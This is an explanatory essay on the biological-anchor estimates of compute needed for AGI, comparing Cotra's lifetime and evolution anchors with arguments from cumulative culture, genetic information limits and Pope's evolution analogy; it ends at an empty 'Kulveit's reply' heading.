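# Cultural accumulation and the evolution and lifetime estimates of the compute needed for AGI

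## Biological anchors and the cultural view of human ability

A biological anchor is a quantity from biology that forecasters use as a first guess at how much computation it would take to train a highly capable AI system. The human brain is the only known example of general intelligence. If forecasters can describe the process that produced it as computation, the amount of computation gives a rough idea of what engineers would have to match. Forecasters have used these anchors mainly to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work, might arrive.

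It is hard to decide which biological process to count when estimating the compute needed for AGI. A newborn takes about three decades to become a capable adult, and its brain performs something like 1e24 operations (1 followed by 24 zeros) in that time. But hundreds of millions of years of evolution had already shaped the newborn's brain, and all the animal nervous systems that lived in those years performed about 1e41 operations. Both processes helped produce human intelligence, but the evolution figure is about 1e17 times the lifetime figure. Neither figure includes a separate term for what people have learned from one another over the generations.

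### What an anchor measures

Computer scientists count computation in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP is a total and FLOP/s is a rate, so a brain that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds performs 1e24 FLOP.

Engineers train a modern AI model rather than writing out its behavior step by step. They start with a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. An automatic procedure changes those values slightly after each example so that the network does a little better on similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, compares this process to a massive amount of trial and error. Training compute is all the computation used in the process, excluding the computation used to run the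 finished model. Bigger models need more training compute because each try takes more arithmetic, and harder tasks need more because the model needs more tries or longer ones.

Ajeya Cotra made the best-known forecast of this kind in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Her forecast was for transformative AI, which she defined as AI that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold. That is not quite the same as AGI, although Cotra thought a single model with such an effect would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. All her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, and better algorithms would lower them.

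Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes the brain's role in this framework as a "proof of concept", so using the framework doesn't require believing that engineers will repeat what biology did. Karnofsky concedes most of the specific criticisms he has heard of the method but still finds it useful for the reason given in his title, *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

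### Cotra's six hypotheses

Cotra weighed six hypotheses about which biological quantity is the best guide. The lifetime and evolution hypotheses each start from a total, the 1e24 and 1e41 above. The other four start from a rate. Cotra put the human brain at about 1e15 FLOP/s and supposed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much, since engineers' designs may be cruder than nature's. To turn that rate into a total she multiplied three numbers:

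training compute = (FLOP per subjective second) × (subjective seconds per useful piece of feedback) × (pieces of feedback needed)

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which is three or four words for a language model. The horizon length is how much subjective time a system must act before one useful piece of training feedback arrives. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* quotes Cotra's definition, which is the amount of data a model must process to show whether a small change to it helped or hurt. Feedback is immediate when a model predicts the next word of a text, but might take years when a model founds a company. The number of pieces of feedback needed rises slightly less than proportionally with the number of parameters.

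One of Cotra's examples shows how much the horizon length matters. She imagined a model somewhat smaller than a mouse's brain that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person can. She set the horizon length to an hour, since people need hours to get good at a game. Training would then take about 2e25 FLOP. If the model got feedback every second instead, the same formula would give 3,600 times less compute.

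Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty and thought anything from one subjective second to several years plausible. She argued for the long values on evolutionary grounds. People learn from far fewer examples than neural networks need, and that ability probably evolved by natural selection, which gets feedback roughly once a generation. So a view about what evolution contributed can change her forecast even if one ignores the evolution anchor.

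| Hypothesis | What it takes from biology | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Total computation of one brain from birth to about age 32 | 1e27; 1e28 after adjustment | 5% |
| Short horizon | The brain's rate; feedback every 1 to 1,000 subjective seconds | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | The brain's rate; as many parameters as the human genome has bytes; feedback every 1 to 32 subjective years | 3e33 | 10% |
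| Medium horizon | The brain's rate; feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3e34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | The brain's rate; feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Total computation of all animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the six | – | 10% |

For the lifetime row, Cotra first set the median about a thousand times higher than 1e24, mostly because she thought artificial systems need far more data than a child does. She then ruled out or marked down amounts of compute that companies could already afford in 2020, since somebody would presumably have built a transformative model by then if so little were enough. This raised the median to 1e28.

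Cotra set the weights by judgment. She was skeptical of both the lifetime and the evolution hypotheses and gave them a combined 15 percent. Dropping them would hardly change the forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). Cotra's central date of about 2050 now looks too late, mostly because she assumed algorithms would improve by about 30 percent a year, while the later estimate is nearer 200 percent.

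The lifetime and evolution estimates matter because they serve as lower and upper bounds on the compute needed for AGI. Cotra thought it about 90 percent likely that evolution's amount of computation, or less, would be enough, which is a strong claim about a technology nobody has built. Karnofsky considers even this upper bound very conservative, because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection. But if both estimates rest on a mistaken view of where human ability comes from, the range between them could be wrong at both ends.

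### Cumulative culture

Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that people learn from one another and improve over generations, until it exceeds what any individual could have invented alone. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, argue that it explains how humans, a tropical species, came to live almost everywhere on land. They accept that the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds, but they argue that no one is smart enough to work out how to survive in even one habitat without help.

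Their main example comes from the Arctic, where ice trapped Sir John Franklin's expedition at King William Island in 1846. The Netsilik Inuit had lived there for almost a thousand years. Franklin's men had a large library, a three-year supply of food and about two years to learn to live off the land, but all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He asked the Netsilik to teach him how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dogs, and he and his crew survived.

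Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had weakened Franklin's men, so their case is not a clean test. The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better one. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed the older, knowledgeable members of this small group, and the survivors lost the kayak, the fishing spear and the bow. They remembered these tools and would still have found them useful, but for about forty years nobody could work out how to make them. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how, and they took up the tools at once. The group's intelligence had presumably not changed in the meantime.

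People end up with tools that none of them could have designed, partly because small improvements are much easier to find than large ones. A small random change to one dimension of a decent bow has about an even chance of making it better, but someone designing a bow from nothing has almost no chance of producing a good one. An animal that cannot imitate has to start over in each generation, whereas a person starts from the bow that earlier people left and may hand on a slightly better one. People also copy whoever succeeds, often without knowing which feature of a tool makes it work, and they combine features from several makers, so a design can improve even when nobody involved understands it.

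Boyd and colleagues argue that culture raises a population's average fitness only if it improves the stock of knowledge as well as saving people the effort of learning for themselves. In their models, imitators who only avoid that effort multiply until much of what they copy is out of date, and the population ends up no better adapted than one without any imitation. This matters for estimates of compute because a child who learns to make a composite bow acquires the result of a search that took many lifetimes and that she could not have done alone.

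Henrich later devoted a book to the thesis, *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), in which he attributes human dominance more to "collective brains", the knowledge that many connected people pool and inherit, than to individual cleverness. The psychologist Michael Tomasello reached a related position by studying children and apes. He argues that evolution gave humans above all a talent for learning from and with other people, and that most other distinctively human abilities develop from using this talent.

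### Comparing toddlers with apes

Tomasello's version makes a testable prediction. If the special human endowment is social, there should be an age, before school and counting, at which children do no better than apes with objects but much better with people, whereas young children should beat apes at everything if humans are simply more intelligent all round. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans in African and Indonesian sanctuaries, and to 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. The physical tasks included tracking a hidden reward and choosing the larger of two quantities. The social tasks involved copying a solution, following a gaze or understanding a pointing gesture.

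| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Theory of mind | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

The children and the chimpanzees tied on the physical tasks, and the children scored about twice as high on the social tasks, which is close to what the cultural view predicts. But much of the social gap comes from the social-learning scale, which had only three trials. The children's average lead over the chimpanzees was 38 points across all three social scales, but about 20 without that one. The tie on the causality scale also comes from averaging very different results. Chimpanzees were far better at reaching a reward with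 a stick (74 percent against 23), while the children did better on all three tasks that required working out a cause before acting. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans might therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts.

The battery may also be too coarse to detect some differences in ability. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave it to 18 macaques and baboons and got scores largely comparable to those of apes. If the tests barely separate monkeys from apes, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees is weaker evidence that the two reason equally well about objects. The chimpanzees also averaged ten years old, whereas the children had most of their development ahead of them. The comparison between toddlers and chimpanzees supports an early and strong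 human advantage in learning from others, but it does not establish that this was the only ability that improved.

Many researchers think that humans also evolved greater individual intelligence. Steven Pinker, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides hold that humans evolved an "improvisational intelligence", a capacity to reason about cause and effect and devise new tools, which social learning then spread. Individual and social ability may also have risen together. In *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*, Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) found that zoo-living Sumatran orangutans, the more sociable species in the wild, solved problems better than zoo-living Bornean ones. They consider this consistent with the idea that selection for learning from others also improves learning alone. If that idea is right, individual brainpower still helps explain human ability alongside culture, and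 estimates of the compute needed for AGI still have to include some of what evolution did to the human brain.

### The claim in two parts

Applied to the two anchors, the cultural view yields this claim:

1. The evolution anchor is too high. It includes the computation of every nervous system over hundreds of millions of years, although much of what separates modern people from other apes came from culture, in far less time and from far fewer brains.
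2. The lifetime anchor is too low. It includes only the computation in one learner's head, although that learner was absorbing results that a great many other people had worked out.

"Too high" and "too low" here are relative to the training compute that AGI needs. The figures could accurately count the computation in biology and still be poor forecasts. One of the two parts could also be true without the other. If a machine can read what people have already discovered instead of rediscovering it, the evolution figure could be far too high while the lifetime figure is about right.

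## How the two figures are calculated

Cotra calculates both figures in Part 3 of her report by multiplying a rate of computation by a length of time. The inputs are rough. She spent less time on the evolution hypothesis than on any of the others, and she expected that more research could easily improve its numbers. She then left the evolution figure unchanged and raised the lifetime figure a thousandfold. Her reasons for both decisions are relevant to whether culture makes the figures inaccurate.

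### The evolution anchor

The evolution count starts from something very primitive, like a few dozen nerve cells connected at random. Cotra's calculation comes down to three numbers:

evolution anchor = (seconds since the first neurons) × (animals alive at one time) × (FLOP/s per animal)

Nearly all animals have neurons, so nervous systems probably appeared around when animals split off from other organisms with complex cells. That was about 600 million years ago, or 2e16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 1e16. Elsewhere in the derivation she gives about a billion years, but the difference is less than a factor of two and disappears in the rounding.

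For the other two numbers she uses nematodes, tiny worms that are among the most numerous animals on Earth. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any moment, and she takes 1e21. The best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has about 7,500 synapses (connections between nerve cells). She assumes that one worm performs about 10,000 FLOP/s. All the nematodes together then perform 1e21 × 1e4 = 1e25 FLOP/s, or 1e41 FLOP over 1e16 seconds.

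Seven billion people at 1e15 FLOP/s each perform about 7e24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as all the nematodes alive today. But the human population reached the billions only very recently, whereas tiny animals have probably been about as common throughout the period as they are now. Even if seven billion people had been alive for the whole of the last 10,000 years, a large overestimate, their brains would have performed about 2e36 FLOP, or 0.002 percent of the total. Counting other large-brained animals would only about double the figure, even if they had existed from the start. Cotra's source on wild animal populations suggests that the animals with the largest brains perform roughly as much computation today as those with very few neurons.

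The evolution anchor therefore depends mainly on the estimated number of nematodes. Modern nematodes, though not human ancestors, stand in for what Cotra calls the "average ancestor", a small creature with hardly any nervous system, alive at some typical moment in the last 600 million years. Uncertainty about the number of nematodes would by itself put the anchor anywhere from 1e40 to 1e42.

### Why Cotra treats it as nearly an upper bound

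Cotra turned the 1e41 estimate into a probability distribution with the same median. She allowed for errors in each of the inputs and for engineers' designs being better or worse than nature's, then gave the distribution a long tail toward smaller amounts. She thinks that if evolution is the right guide, the amount of computation it used would be enough, and there is a substantial chance that much less would be enough too.

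AGI may need less compute than evolution used, partly because natural selection wastes computation. An animal population grows as large as its habitat can support, which is probably far larger than an efficient search would need. Survival and reproduction also depend a good deal on luck, so they are a noisy measure of how well an animal's brain works. Engineers could run smaller populations and test them directly for the abilities they want.

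Machine learning had also produced some of the abilities that evolution selected for, such as recognizing objects and controlling movement, with far less computation. Cotra gives the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which took about 1e23 FLOP to train. All animals' nervous systems together perform that much computation in under a second. AlphaStar played a complicated game very well, but if evolution's total were a good guide to what machines need, it should have been only about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably like tiny jellyfish. The comparison is strong evidence about narrow skills with clear feedback, but weaker evidence about general intelligence, which no system had at the time.

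Cotra kept the median at 1e41, even though these arguments suggest a much lower one, partly to keep the report simple and partly because she thought she might have undercounted. The count leaves out the precursors of true neurons, and for an animal with very few neurons, simulating its DNA might take more computation than simulating its nervous system. She admits that leaving the median alone is an "easy fudge" to make up for such omissions.

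The other hypotheses also limited how low she could set the evolution estimate. The long-horizon hypothesis has a median of 1e38, and lowering the evolution estimate by several orders of magnitude would have put it below that. This seemed strange to her because the evolution hypothesis is supposed to describe a world in which engineers' training methods are worse than the long-horizon hypothesis assumes. She also wanted to allow for machine learning researchers who would say that even evolution's total compute isn't enough.

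Cotra gives them a 10 percent chance of being right, and could see someone else saying 25 percent but not 50. Her last argument is based on the size of 1e41, which was almost twenty orders of magnitude more computation than anyone could reasonably afford in 2020. With that much, engineers could train a model more than 100 million times larger than those of the day, on far more data than existing trends would call for. Hardly any expert has thought about a training run of that size, so she doubts that anyone could be confident it would fail. This argument rests on the lack of good reasons for pessimism, and it makes 1e41 only a soft upper bound.

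### The lifetime anchor

The lifetime anchor needs only two numbers. Cotra supposes that an intelligent person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to get from infancy to peak productivity. At 1e15 FLOP/s, the person's brain performs

1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

in that time. The count includes every second, asleep or awake. Starting it at conception instead of birth would make no material difference.

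This figure is only about ten times the compute DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar. It would be the right guide if engineers' designs and training methods were about as efficient as human learning, which Cotra doubted. Her rate-based hypotheses assumed that a transformative model would run at ten times the brain's rate, but she thought this figure needed an adjustment of more than tenfold and gave four reasons.

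First, existing models need far more data than people do. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A person reading at normal speed would need about 100 lifetimes of 32 years to read them. AlphaStar trained on about 10,000 lifetimes of play, and OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, on about 200. None of these systems was transformative, and Cotra saw no reason to expect that a transformative one would need much less data.

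Model size also affects total training compute in two ways. A model that does more arithmetic per second usually has more parameters, and a model with more parameters needs more data. A tenfold increase in arithmetic per second therefore raises training compute by about a hundredfold.

Her third reason is an analogy with manufacturing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies tend to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but cost 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to make. Cotra thought a brain's FLOP/s is more like the energy a device uses while running, and the computation of a whole childhood is more like the energy needed to manufacture the device. If the analogy holds, the lifetime anchor needs the larger correction. The analogy is loose, though, because training a brain is different from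 manufacturing one.

The last reason is that evolution may have given babies some inborn grasp of what faces look like, how languages are built, where one object ends and another begins, and how things fall and collide. Engineers may need extra computation to find out by trial and error how to build the same knowledge into a model, or the model may need extra training to learn it.

Cotra writes that she chose the size of the shift, a factor of about a thousand, "somewhat arbitrarily" rather than calculating it from these reasons. This put the median at 1e27. She gave the distribution a long tail toward larger amounts because she thought that if a thousand lifetimes' worth of computation weren't enough, the true requirement could be far higher.

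The four reasons Cotra gives in Part 3 do not include inherited culture. The last one concerns a head start that children get through their genes. The point about data comes closest, since people wrote the text that GPT-3 trained on, but Cotra measures that text by how long it would take to read. Text of the same length with nothing useful in it would also come to 100 lifetimes. Her thousandfold shift might be large enough to cover the contribution of culture, but she did not choose it for that purpose.

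She also considered two ways the lifetime hypothesis could be true. Engineers might manage with a model no larger than a mouse's brain that gets useful feedback every few seconds. She thought this unlikely, because their designs would have to be much more efficient than the ones natural selection found. Otherwise, they would need a model the size of a human brain that learns from far fewer examples than machine learning trends suggested, and she knew of no plausible way to build one quickly.

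### Discounting what companies could already afford

Even after the thousandfold shift, the lifetime hypothesis still gave substantial probability to amounts of computation that companies could buy in 2020. AlphaStar had cost around $1 million to train. Many companies could have spent $30 million, or even $1 billion, on a model likely to transform the economy, but none had done so. Cotra took this as evidence that such a model needed more computation.

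Cotra applied the argument to all six hypotheses with a simple rule. Amounts of compute below AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP got a probability of about zero, amounts above 1e27 FLOP got no penalty, and between the two the penalty shrank steadily with each order of magnitude. The rule removed about 30 percent of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, about 10 percent of the short-horizon hypothesis's, and less than 5 percent of each of the others'. The 30 percent loss made the lifetime hypothesis as a whole less credible, which is one reason she gave it so little weight.

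The rule is based on a view about markets. If 1e24 or 1e25 FLOP were enough, investors would have priced AI companies absurdly low, and the value AI models added to the economy would have had to jump very quickly from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions. Cotra doesn't claim that markets are always efficient or that technology always advances smoothly, but she would have expected AI to be earning much more already if it was that close.

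The argument is weaker than it first appears, because a company with enough money for the hardware may not know what to train. Cotra's definition of the compute requirement gives researchers two to five years to design the system with the algorithms of 2020, so a company that could afford the computation in 2020 might still have needed several years of design work to use it well. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, later rejected the discount altogether. The 1e28 in Cotra's forecast is also only partly a biological figure. It starts from 1e24 for one brain, then adds three orders of magnitude for the four reasons above and one more because nobody had yet built such a system.

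### How fast the brain computes

Several critics have disputed the counts for reasons unrelated to culture. The brain's computing rate matters most for the lifetime anchor, because that figure is directly proportional to it.

Joe Carlsmith investigated this rate for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). One of his methods estimates the computation needed to imitate the brain's mechanisms closely enough to do what the brain does. On that basis, he finds it plausible that 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s would be enough. He describes his numbers as back-of-the-envelope calculations and warns that the science is far from settled.

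In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith asks how much computing power would be enough, not the least that could work. He compares the problem to wondering whether one has enough bricks to build a bridge. If a bridge already exists, it is natural to count its bricks, although a cleverer builder might need fewer. He also leaves out other things a computer needs, such as memory and the speed of moving data in and out of it.

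His range puts the lifetime anchor anywhere from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP. The evolution anchor might move with it. Cotra's rates for people and for worms are both very roughly one to ten FLOP/s per synapse, so if a synapse performs a hundred times more computation than she assumes, both anchors rise a hundredfold and the ratio between them stays the same. A shift of two orders of magnitude in either direction is also small compared with the range of her model's answer for training compute, which she said in a 2021 interview spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

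### The cost of an environment

Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, argues that rerunning evolution would require simulating the animals' environment as well as their neurons. A nervous system does nothing useful without something to respond to. He compares the simulation to running AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which requires a record of the board as well as a neural network.

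Sempere doesn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be. His low-end example is the video game Minecraft, which runs on about 5e11 FLOP/s. His high-end example is a whole planet with a realistic atmosphere, for which he mentions a £1.2 billion supercomputer that runs at 6e16 FLOP/s and was built only to simulate weather and climate. Both figures are far below the 1e25 FLOP/s for Cotra's worms. The environment would add substantially to the total compute only if it had to be far more detailed than a weather model, or if every creature needed a rich world of its own. Sempere thinks most readers should change their forecasts only slightly. He suggests a change of about 0.1 percent for people who pay little attention to the evolution anchor, and about 10 percent for people who greatly favored Cotra's forecast over others and now replace its evolution component with much longer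 timelines. Anyone who relied mainly on the evolution anchor might make a much larger change.

Cotra discusses the computation needed to run a model's environment in a passage that a reader quoted in the forum discussion of Sempere's post. She assumes that running the model takes much more computation than running the environment. This is plainly true of a model that works only with text, images or video. She is less sure about simulated worlds, but notes that a game-playing program and the game itself use roughly similar amounts of computation. She therefore added no separate term for the environment.

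Another participant in that discussion tried to work out whether there would be enough compute to simulate a decent environment. If the neurons use 1e25 FLOP/s, adding 4e24 for the environment would not noticeably change the total. The Earth's surface is about 5e14 square meters, so this allows about 1e10 FLOP/s per square meter, or the equivalent of a high-end graphics card to handle the physics of each ten-by-ten-meter patch. Sempere replied that the patches would be awkward to join up because animals and objects move between them.

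The evolution anchor would be much higher if each worm needed its own simulation. There are so many worms that 4e24 FLOP/s leaves only a few thousand FLOP/s for each. Giving every worm 1e11 FLOP/s, as much as a modest graphics card, would raise the anchor by about seven orders of magnitude, to 1e48. The participant who did this calculation thought that worms probably don't need that much compute. The dispute depends on how simple a world could be and still produce intelligent life, which nobody in the discussion could say.

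### A review of the criticisms and an estimate from energy

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt tried to extend Sempere's argument but gave up after about 20 hours. Instead, they collected the main criticisms of the evolution anchor and recorded how much each would change it. They estimated Sempere's addition at between 5e27 and at least 4e29 FLOP. The lower figure is the compute needed to run one copy of Minecraft for all 1e16 seconds. Both figures are negligible compared with 1e41 FLOP.

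Other proposals on their list are much larger. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger meanderingmoose, questions whether evolution is a safe upper bound. Ahuja and Schmidt attribute to this essay an estimate of 1e60 FLOP for simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule. Ege Erdil suggested adding up to six orders of magnitude to account for observer selection effects, which arise because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to make such estimates. Jennifer Lin argued that a rerun of evolution would also need simulated bodies and a way to search through possible brain designs, but she gave no figure for either. In the other direction, Marius Hobbhahn would cut the weight of the hypothesis from 10 percent to 3 percent because he considers evolution a very inefficient method.

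Erdil also proposed a method that avoids counting neurons, which is to estimate how much computation the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered. He used Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy a computation can theoretically use, and got 1e45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt thought this was much too high, since no animal comes near the theoretical minimum. When they used the efficiency of the human brain instead, they got 6e40. With the efficiency of the whole human body, which also uses energy to move and keep warm, they got 2e40. They regard both as conservative upper limits, because the average living thing turns energy into computation less efficiently than a person does.

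The energy estimate adds little confidence to Cotra's 1e41 until someone resolves a discrepancy in it. It uses a different method and is within a factor of five of her figure, but its numbers are hard to reproduce from the method as described. Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7e17 watts, and a 20-watt brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s gets 5e13 FLOP from each joule. Over 1e16 seconds that makes nearly 1e47 FLOP, about a million times more than 6e40. Ahuja and Schmidt don't explain the difference in their summary, which they published as an unpolished, not fully fact-checked draft.

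| Change to the calculation | Anchor | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Brain runs at 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s (Carlsmith) | Lifetime | 1e22 to 1e26 |
| 1e20 to 1e22 nematodes instead of 1e21 | Evolution | 1e40 to 1e42 |
| Sunlight converted at the body's or the brain's efficiency (Ahuja and Schmidt) | Evolution | 2e40 or 6e40 |
| One copy of Minecraft added | Evolution | 1e41, unchanged |
| Sunlight converted at the theoretical limit (Erdil) | Evolution | 1e45 |
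| Observer selection effects (Erdil) | Evolution | up to 1e47 |
| A modest graphics card added for every worm | Evolution | 1e48 |
| Whole Earth simulated molecule by molecule (meanderingmoose) | Evolution | 1e60 |

The results differ so much partly because the critics are answering different questions. Ahuja and Schmidt distinguish the compute evolution actually used to produce human intelligence from the compute people would need to imitate the process on computers. Cotra's count of neurons is an attempt to estimate the first. Evolution's environment already existed, so the compute needed to simulate one counts only toward the second. This distinction is also why Ahuja and Schmidt stopped work on Sempere's problem. To make the simulation feasible, they would have had to shrink the world and its populations, and they would then have been guessing what might be enough to produce intelligence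 instead of measuring what had been enough.

Most of the numerical corrections would raise the evolution anchor, and by far more than the energy estimates would lower it. This debate therefore gives little support to the claim that culture makes 1e41 too high, so that claim needs a separate argument.

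## What passes from one generation to the next

Animals learn throughout their lives, but in a species without culture, offspring inherit only their parents' genes, so what a parent learned is lost when it dies. A generation's only lasting effect is to make some gene variants slightly more common, because the animals that carried them left more offspring. The next generation starts learning from almost the same point as the last. The evolution anchor counts the computation in every generation's nervous systems, whether or not any descendant received the results.

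### How much the genes hold

DNA is a string of four kinds of chemical letter, so specifying each letter takes two bits, the answers to two yes-or-no questions. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which makes 6e9 bits, or 7.5e8 bytes, the number behind Cotra's genome hypothesis. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, call 6e9 bits the most the genome could conceivably hold. They think the genome probably holds far less, because much of the sequence is to some degree random.

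Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, first try the obvious way to get a more realistic figure, which is to count only the letters that matter. In at least 7 percent of the human genome, small changes typically reduce an organism's chances of surviving and reproducing. That 7 percent is about 49 megabytes, enough for the text of 80 average English books.

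Peck and Waxman then explain why this count is unreliable. They use a standard model of evolution in which a population starts with a random genome and improves one mutation at a time. If the effect of every letter depends on all the others, a population with a genome of 5 million letters gets stuck after about 17 improvements. Any single change would then be harmful, so the count would include 10 million bits from selection, even though nearly all of the genome is still the original random sequence. This case is extreme, but genes affect one another in all living things, so 49 megabytes could be a large overestimate.

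Selection can also spread one bit over many letters. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, selection acted weakly on 1,000 places in the genome and maintained 88 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per place. The 7.5e8 bytes are therefore a firm maximum, but biologists have no agreed figure for how much of it selection has filled.

### How fast selection can add information

Selection works through some animals reproducing and others not, so the number of offspring limits how much information it can add. If each pair of parents has 16 offspring and the population stays the same size, on average only two of the 16 will reproduce. That is a selection of one in eight, or 3 bits of information. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives this example and puts mammals at roughly 1 bit per generation, which is the total for all the genes under selection in the whole population.

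Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a formula of this kind that he first derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring, then

maximum long-term gain per generation ≈ log2(N / 2) bits

Worden measures information in the visible traits of a species. If half of a population has blue eyes and half has brown, and later all of it has blue eyes, the species has gained one bit. He estimates that animals with brains have lived through about 100 million generations. If a tenth of a bit per generation went into the nervous system, the design of any animal's brain could contain at most about 10 million bits, or little more than a megabyte. The tenth of a bit is only an illustration, but even a full bit per generation would raise this limit only tenfold.

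The human brain grew quickly only in the last 2 million years, less than 1 percent of that time. Worden concludes that at most a few percent of its design is new, and that humans mainly have more of the circuits other primates have. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, had already found a low total by a different method. He based his calculation on the reproductive losses a population suffers while a better gene variant replaces a worse one, and got about 1e8 bits for whole organisms over the last 500 million years, or one bit for each of Worden's generations.

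The physicist David MacKay argued in 1999 that sexual species can gain genetic information much faster. In his model a genome has G bits, each either good or bad, and an animal's fitness is the number of good ones. When mutation is the only source of variety, the population gains about 1 bit per generation. When parents mix their genes, the offspring differ from the average by about √G good bits. If the less fit half dies, the average rises by about that much, and mixing restores the variety. With 1e8 bits, Worden's figure for the human genome, the gain is about 10,000 bits per generation. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) gives the same square-root rule for sexual species when selection removes the least fit.

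Worden replies that the benefits of good genes don't simply add up. If one enzyme in a chain of chemical reactions fails, the whole chain fails, however good the others are. He also estimates how long a useful new trait would take to spread, assuming it needs 40 bits, raises fitness by 20 percent and evolves in ten equal stages. Each stage begins in one animal in 16 and takes about 130 generations to reach half the population. The whole trait therefore takes about 1,300 generations, which is about 0.03 bits per generation. But this example covers only one trait, while MacKay's rate comes from many useful variants spreading at once.

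Hledík and colleagues derived a more general limit, proportional to the size of the population and to how much its members differ in fitness. They found that weak selection is the most efficient, adding up to N times as much information as very strong selection for the same total variation in fitness, where N is the number of individuals. Kimura and Worden got much stricter limits because their calculations left out chance, so one bit per generation is not a universal limit. The published limits for a species like ours range from about 1 to about 10,000 bits per generation, and nobody has measured how close human ancestors came to any of them.

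### Pope's argument

A brain learns much faster than this. That difference is central to *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), an essay by the AI researcher Quintin Pope that won first prize in an Open Philanthropy contest. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly start to grow much faster than its training had been improving them. People who expect this often point to human history, because human abilities grew enormously in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Pope thinks that growth had a specific cause that AI development doesn't share.

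He treats learning as a series of updates, or small changes to what a brain knows. He assumes two updates per second, which he considers conservative, and a generation of 20 years:

2 updates per second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Evolution makes one update to the genes per generation. In a species without culture, the 1.2 billion updates in each brain are lost at death. Humans pass some of theirs on. Pope compares this to distillation, a machine learning technique in which engineers train a new model on the output of an older one. If only one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns permanently enters the culture, about 120,000 updates survive, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than the genes.

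The result depends heavily on assumptions. Pope chose the surviving fraction of one ten-thousandth for illustration, and he counts updates rather than bits. His ratio holds if each surviving update is worth one bit and selection adds one bit per generation. With MacKay's 10,000 bits per generation, culture would be only about 12 times faster. Many updates also add nothing to shared knowledge, because they teach a child things that every child learns anyway, such as how to control its limbs. On the other hand, Pope thinks each update in a brain probably achieves more than a step of evolution does. If the genes gain only one bit per generation, culture is still faster unless fewer than about one update in a billion survives. Culture can therefore probably be faster than selection, but the factor of 100,000 is little more than a guess.

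Pope argues that this explains why human abilities grew so suddenly. The brains of human ancestors had been improving smoothly, but this made little difference while most of each generation's learning was lost. Once people could build on what their parents had learned, they could use a huge capacity for learning that had been going to waste. The jump could happen only once, because later generations were no longer losing nearly everything they learned.

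Pope thinks engineers have no comparable waste to eliminate. To copy evolution, they would have to train a model for billions of steps, delete it, make one small change to the design and start again. Instead, they put most of their computation into one large model. They do train each new model from scratch, but each uses several times as much computation as the one before, so reusing the old computation would not add much. Pope still thinks AI could advance very quickly if AI systems did AI research or collected their own training data, but he doesn't think human evolution is evidence that it will.

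### Kulveit's reply

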